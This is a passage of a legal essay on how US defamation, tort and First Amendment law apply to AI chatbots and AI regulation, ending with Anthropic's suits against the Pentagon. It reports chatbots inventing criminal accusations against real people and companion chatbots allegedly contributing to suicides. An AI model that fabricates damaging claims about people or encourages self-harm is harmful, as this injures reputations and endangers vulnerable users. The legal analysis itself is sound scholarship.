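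Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statement that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights this theory of actual malice, which Adams called sensational but allowed to proceed. The chatbot's statement is poor evidence because a language model can generate a false account of its own design as easily as a false criminal record, and a user can lead it toward the answer he wants. The letters are much better evidence of actual malice.

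Notice has limits too, as James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois federal court shows. Keene, a self-described former FBI operative, complained in May 2025 that AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September, and that Keene amended his complaint in October. He alleges that Google privately apologized for the error, and that the claim about a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, more than a year after he first complained. That fits Volokh's theory well. But Keene also complains that later overviews called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin," and his correction of a different statement is weaker evidence that Google knew these were false.

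A company can stop a repeated libel by blocking the person's name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answers when asked about several people, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a block also keeps users from getting true information about an elected official.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *Law of Risky Agents*, describe AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions. They would hold the companies behind these programs to reasonable care in design, training and use, so courts would not have to look for a guilty mind. This is a more developed version of Feldman's tort model. Their approach needs little change in defamation law for private plaintiffs, but it conflicts with *Sullivan* for public figures, because the Supreme Court derived the actual malice rule from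 the First Amendment and a state cannot replace it with negligence.

There had been nine American libel suits over AI output by June 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck in August 2025 and hired him to advise on political bias in its chatbot, according to The Verge's November 2025 article *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. The article also reported that no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, and none is known to have done so since.

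### Section 230

None of these suits could succeed if Section 230 applied. Under the statute, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider," a term that includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a user posts on Facebook that the radio host embezzled money, the host can sue the user but not Facebook. When a chatbot composes the accusation, no other person has made it, so Volokh thinks the statute does not apply. In 2024, Joel Simon called this the consensus in his Columbia Journalism Review article. Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit.

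Derek Bambauer, a law professor, and Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist, argued the opposite in *Authorbots* (2023). In their view, a language model responds to a user's prompt by predicting likely sequences of words from text that other people wrote, so its output still derives from information others provided. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes a related argument from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a recommendation algorithm as a passive channel for terrorist posts. *Taamneh* is weak support, because the Court decided it under an antiterrorism law and did not interpret Section 230.

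Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that the remix argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can show that the false statement did not exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. Human authors also rearrange words they have read, and nobody thinks this excuses them from libel. This reply is convincing for the invented embezzlement but less so for summaries of real documents, the subject of the two suits Volokh added to his count in June. One involves Sergii Grybniak, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had charged, and the plaintiffs say the AI output overstated published allegations. The claim to immunity is strongest when a chatbot copies an accusation word for word and weaker when it makes the accusation worse, because it has then contributed the harmful part.

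Courts seem to be moving toward Volokh's view. In March 2026 a federal court in California ruled against Meta in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter of the law firm Katten write that if other courts follow the decision, Section 230 may no longer cover advertisements made with a platform's own AI tools. Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen of the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) find that judges have become more reluctant to apply the statute at the dismissal stage. Reason magazine reports Volokh's concern that applying Section 230 to chatbots could leave a libeled person with nobody to sue. It would also prevent Feldman's tort model from applying to most of what chatbots write.

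Companies also have difficulty claiming both First Amendment protection as speakers and immunity under Section 230, because they must present the output as their own expression for the first and as somebody else's for the second. A company that relies only on its users' right to receive information avoids this contradiction.

### Falsehoods that injure nobody in particular

Sullivan, an Alabama official, won $500,000 from a jury over an advertisement with factual errors. The Supreme Court treated the award as government action and overturned it. The Court reasoned that free debate inevitably produces some false statements and needs "breathing space" to survive.

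In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court applied a similar principle to a lie with no individual victim. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was a federal crime. Six justices voted to strike down the statute but did not agree on a single opinion. A four-justice plurality rejected the government's argument that false statements have no First Amendment protection simply because they are false. It distinguished defamation and fraud, where the falsehood causes a legally recognized harm.

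*Alvarez* therefore does not help OpenAI against a plaintiff like Walters, but it matters when a chatbot tells thousands of users that a vaccine contains a tracking device. Defamation law does not apply to that statement, because it does not identify a person. A user who refuses the vaccine and falls ill might sue for negligence, but would have to show that the company owed a duty of care and that the answer caused the illness. Nobody can sue over the damage to public understanding, and after *Alvarez* a legislature could not change that simply by making companies pay for every false answer. Liability under Feldman's model therefore covers very little misinformation.

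### Bad advice and suicide

People who are physically harmed by acting on false information can at least show an injury, but the leading precedent is against them. In 1988 two mushroom gatherers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In the Free Speech Center article on AI liability, Tyler Tone of FIRE argues that the same rules should govern chatbot answers. He notes that courts also rejected suits blaming suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and on an Ozzy Osbourne song.

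*Winter* is less favorable to AI companies than Tone suggests. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, while an AI company builds the system that composes the answer. The court also distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains the history of mushroom gathering, but it is closer to a chart when it identifies a mushroom from a user's photograph.

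Tone also compares a chatbot's words to advice from a stranger. He cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a water-filled trench, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court found no liability for the taunts, because an adult in full possession of his faculties can disregard what he hears. That reasoning does not apply to a fourteen-year-old, or to an adult whose messages show that he is losing touch with reality. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's First Amendment defense and upheld her manslaughter conviction for urging her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself.

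Tone accepts that knowingly helping someone commit a crime is different from providing general information. Courts let a suit proceed against the publisher of a detailed manual for contract killers, for example. But he doubts that AI developers could foresee how one user among millions will act. That doubt is reasonable for a single question about medicine doses, but weaker when the company's own system has recorded weeks of conversation about suicide or when earlier complaints have described the same failure.

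Plaintiffs have the best chance when they object to a design choice rather than an idea. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway allowed product liability claims over defects in the Character.AI app, but not over the ideas it expressed. Courts will not always accept the distinction. A family sued Netflix over how its algorithm recommended a series about a teenager's suicide, and the judge dismissed the suit because "without the content, there would be no claim." But a jury could find that a company should have checked users' ages, or alerted a parent after repeated mentions of suicide, without deciding what a chatbot may say. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung has a harder case, because his complaint is about the advice itself.

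## Which AI laws the First Amendment allows

Tort suits begin only after someone has been harmed. Most of Feldman's April 2023 column is about what government could do before then. The measures he describes depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be.

The most extreme regulation Feldman considers is state control. He cites a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which nearly half of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though only 17% of the researchers replied and a quarter of those put the chance at zero. If governments took such a threat seriously, he writes, they would treat AI companies like arms makers, with security-cleared scientists and constant supervision. Some might nationalize the companies or outlaw the research, because he thinks no government will let private parties control technology that it believes could destroy its citizens.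 He does not say that AI is already that dangerous.

For smaller dangers, he considers prison terms for people who use AI to commit fraud or stalk someone, and possibly for whoever built the system. Civil statutes with fines could deter other harms, and he notes that existing laws against race and sex discrimination may already apply to AI. Congress could also create an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He thinks an expert agency might handle a complex field better than Congress, but warns that the industry could capture it, especially if qualified regulators have to come from the industry. Workers who fear for their jobs might also lobby the agency, and agencies bring bureaucracy and waste. He has no specific objection to criminal penalties or fines, but concludes that all kinds of regulation have "noteworthy flaws" and may all be necessary.

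Feldman did not assess whether the First Amendment allows these measures. That depends on what each rule forbids or requires. It sometimes also depends on whether the amendment covers AI output, though less often than one would expect from the debate over AI speech.

### A license before release

Suppose Congress creates Feldman's agency and bars companies from releasing a powerful model without its approval. Before approving a model, officials test whether it gives useful help with biological weapons and whether it spreads "harmful misinformation."

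If the First Amendment covers AI output, this license is a prior restraint, because officials decide in advance what the public may read. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films and required censors to go to court promptly and prove their case. The AI agency would need similar procedures, and criteria precise enough to stop an official from refusing a model just because he dislikes it. The misinformation test would almost certainly fail. The weapons test has a better chance of surviving if the government can show that release would seriously raise the risk of mass death and that acting after release would be too late.

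The closest case to Feldman's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is from 1979, when a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case months later, after similar information had appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the order. The case is weak support for a permanent licensing system, but it shows that a judge may accept a prior restraint when the danger is great enough.

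If the amendment does not cover AI output, the agency needs only a rational reason, as it would for licensing a drug. A developer who wants to publish the model itself might still raise a First Amendment objection. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that requiring a license to publish encryption source code was a prior restraint, although the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The panel stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, which nobody does with the billions of numbers in a trained model.

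Among Feldman's measures, the agency is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A state takeover would burden speech more, but he expects one only if there is a credible threat to human survival, and no government interest is stronger than survival. An agency, by contrast, would refuse models in ordinary times. It would be much easier to defend if it licensed companies according to how well they guard their models against theft, because then no official would have to judge the models' answers.

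Lawfare's podcast has discussed whether licensing of this kind is inevitable for the most advanced models. According to its notes, Anthropic's Mythos model changed the Trump administration's view of AI risk, but the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require testing before release. The podcast also considered voluntary testing by the government, which avoids the constitutional problem as long as a company is really free to refuse.

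### A ban on election deepfakes

California tried such a ban in 2024. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, had posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad in which an AI clone of her voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire." Governor Gavin Newsom said that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and he signed two bills that September. One let candidates, officials and recipients sue people who knowingly distributed deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to block or label such content.

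Kohls sued in *Kohls v. Bonta*. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law on distributors, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel." The law was content-based, so California had to satisfy strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that the state has an interest in honest elections, but he found that the law restricted too much protected speech and that critics could answer a false video with their own speech. The law allowed a parody only if it carried a label in type so large that it would have covered Kohls's whole picture. In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws, the one on distributors under the First Amendment and the one on platforms under Section 230. No appeals court is known to have changed those rulings.

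Many other states have similar laws. The advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 22 since 2019 when First Amendment Watch interviewed scholars about them for *Does the First Amendment Protect Political Deepfakes?* FIRE's *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* likens the alarm about deepfakes to an 1858 attack on the telegraph as "too fast for the truth." The comparison is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a narrower law would fail. For example, a state could forbid fake recordings that give voters the wrong election date. It could prove that such a law prevents a specific harm, which a correction may come too late to stop.

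Even if the First Amendment did not cover AI output, *Kohls* would hardly change, because the state was restricting a human speaker, Kohls, who wrote the joke, edited the video and posted it. The lack of coverage would matter only for a rule about the generator, such as a ban on image models that depict candidates. Without that coverage, the state could defend the ban much more easily, although users could still object that it took away a tool for making satire.

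The law Feldman proposes in *Grok fakes are a digital assault. Make it a crime* is narrower than California's ban in some respects and broader in others. It would cover only photographs and AI images that look like photographs. It would exempt cartoons, as well as parodies of public figures that do not aim to mislead, and people could make "all the memes you want" about politicians. He does not mention voices, so his law would apparently not cover the Harris video. But it would apply to any identifiable person at any time, and he says that fake images should not count as newsworthy.

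He justifies this by treating a person's image as property. The Supreme Court gave the idea some support in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977), when it let a human cannonball sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act. But that case concerned a performer's livelihood, and Feldman would extend the right from commercial use to any use for someone's "own purposes." Courts have often protected unauthorized portrayals of people in biographies, films and news reports, so his claim that the First Amendment has never protected misappropriation is true only if "misappropriation" excludes those portrayals. A law limited to realistic sexual images would be easier to defend than the broad one he wants.

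### A label on AI-generated content

California's AI Transparency Act, also passed in 2024, requires large AI companies to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems produce and to offer users a visible label. Another state could go further and require a visible label, "made with AI," on all AI output, including text.

If the First Amendment covers AI output, the test for a labeling law depends on who has to add the label. For a company selling a product, courts may apply *Zauderer* (1985), which allows the state to require factual and uncontroversial information in commercial advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The state would have to show that people are mistaking AI material for something else. A requirement that users add the label is much harder to defend. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*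 (1995), the Supreme Court upheld a woman's right to hand out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A state that made her disclose the software she used to write them would face a similar objection, and probably strict scrutiny.

In slides for Kentucky legislators, Coleman (2026) lists watermarks, labels and risk assessments as possible compelled speech. He notes that courts often reject disclosure requirements that are subjective or too burdensome. FIRE makes a similar objection to broad state AI bills. The objection is strong when a company must report whether its model is "biased," because that requires an opinion, but weak for a hidden marker that states a plain fact and that readers see only if they look for it.

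An AI company could still have a First Amendment case against a labeling law even if AI output is not speech. Cigarettes are not speech, but tobacco companies can challenge the warnings on the packet under the First Amendment because the state is making them deliver a message. A short factual label would probably be upheld under *Zauderer* whether or not AI output is speech.

### A duty on companion chatbots

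California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It also requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. These two duties raise different First Amendment problems.

The referral is compelled speech, and whether it is required depends on what the user has written, so a court that holds that the First Amendment covers AI output might apply strict scrutiny. The state could still win, because preventing suicide is a compelling interest, and a hotline number is accurate, takes up two lines and doesn't change the rest of the conversation. The state would need evidence that companies can reliably recognize signs of suicide risk and that referrals help.

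The duty to prevent "suicide content" is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If a company read it broadly, the chatbot might refuse to discuss *Anna Karenina*, or to talk with someone whose brother had killed himself. The state would do better to forbid only encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it. If AI output is not speech, both duties need only a rational basis, though the company could still contest the wording of a message the state dictates.

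Federal proposals such as the GUARD Act go much further. As introduced, the act would bar minors from AI companions and require age checks. Blaze Media's *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026) criticized the Senate Judiciary Committee for approving it. If the First Amendment covers AI output, a complete ban for minors resembles the limit on violent video games that the Supreme Court struck down in *Brown*. The government would have to explain why crisis referrals and parental controls are not enough.

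Lyons argues that courts should consider a regulation's purpose and how its enforcement affects speech. TechFreedom accepts that states have some room to act but calls it "narrow" and says legislatures "are not finding" the openings that remain. The crisis referral is probably one of them.

### Rules about how a company builds its model

Colorado's 2024 AI law resembles the civil statutes in Feldman's column. It requires companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, challenged the law in the spring of 2026 in the suit Stanger and Schneier describe. No court is known to have ruled on the company's claim that building Grok is expressive.

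The First Amendment claim should fail for a hiring tool even if the amendment covers AI output. Rejecting an applicant is an act, whether a person or an AI system writes the letter. The Supreme Court remarked in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" without being a law about speech.

The law is harder to defend where it regulates conversation. It exempts chatbots that answer questions, but only if the company's usage policy forbids "discriminatory or harmful" content, so a company may have to adopt a content rule to avoid the law's other duties. The definition of discrimination also excludes uses meant to increase diversity, which a challenger could call viewpoint discrimination. Colorado might have to meet strict scrutiny on both points. If neither Grok's output nor the work of building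 it is speech, the state would need only a rational basis for the law.

Özden argues that building a model is itself expressive, regardless of its output. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document about values, called Claude's constitution. Özden argues that the document is expressive and that the training is too, because researchers have to judge, for example, whether the model has become too preachy. If he is right, a content-based law on the document or the training would face strict scrutiny.

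He illustrates the consequences with two versions of a law on robot bodyguards. The first, "No person shall knowingly train a civilian AI to kill people," regulates what a company teaches its model. The second, "No civilian robot shall kill a person," regulates what the robot does, so the company could comply by adding a hardware lock without changing its document. Özden thinks only the first version would face strict scrutiny. He fears that without this protection Congress could order every model to support the current president.

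The argument is weakest where it relies on training. People also make judgments when they design brakes, and nobody thinks that makes a brake standard a speech restriction. Özden is also too confident that transparency laws need only a rational basis, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. A plan for preventing theft or accidents is less controversial than a definition of hate speech, but a company could bring a similar challenge.

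Mei (2026) explains why the current Supreme Court might be receptive to companies' First Amendment claims. In her account, the Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the free circulation of information toward protecting editorial control. Once judges see content moderation as editorial judgment, rules that require or forbid it are presumptively invalid. She thinks this shift threatens the amendment's democratic purpose. The risk is greater for AI if a company can claim editorial freedom over a model that millions of people consult.

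### Pressure without a statute

Officials can influence a model without passing a law. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books, and police officers visited to ask what the distributors had done about them. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court still held the practice unconstitutional. The rule in *Vullo* builds on that decision, and it would clearly help an AI company if the First Amendment covers its chatbot's answers.

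Government purchasing is harder to judge. Frazier writes that federal officials have become intensely interested in the values of AI models, and cites a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies and the purchasing rules that followed in December. An agency can choose the product it wants, including a chatbot with a neutral tone. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require health groups to adopt its position on prostitution in order to receive funding. By that reasoning, officials may specify the model they buy, but may not use the contract to change the version the company sells to everyone else.

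### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it sued in both California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes.

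To prove retaliation, Anthropic must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something serious enough to discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a reason for the government's action. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas trash hauler said that his county had ended his contract because he criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, and it did not have to decide whether hauling trash is expressive. Anthropic's public statements about AI safety are human speech, as the hauler's criticism was, even if Claude's output is not.

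The motive is hard to prove. Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, describes the claim as one of punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" Anthropic's positions on safety. Expressing a position is speech, but refusing a contract term may be ordinary business conduct. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes the same distinction, then cites evidence on Anthropic's side: Trump called it a "WOKE COMPANY," and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric." The brief by FIRE (2026) and its allies also defends Claude's safeguards as protected design choices. If a court agreed, the refusal itself would be protected and the distinction would matter less.

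In California, Judge Rita Lin found in a March order that the government apparently wanted "to make an example of Anthropic for its public stance" (Reason, *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'*, 2026). On August 27, she ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. She found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a risk (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal.

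The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, by contrast, left the other designation in force in April while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm, but according to MeriTalk they saw no proof that the case had chilled its speech. On September 25 the court ruled against the company two to one. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

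The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the case before Lin included an order for every federal agency to stop using Claude and the case in Washington did not. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it is a much weaker explanation for that wider order, so the officials' insults count for more there. Even so, the courts clearly read the government's motives differently. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can win despite a bad motive if it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway.

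Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive.

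Feldman, who advised Anthropic until 2023, has made no known public comment on either suit.
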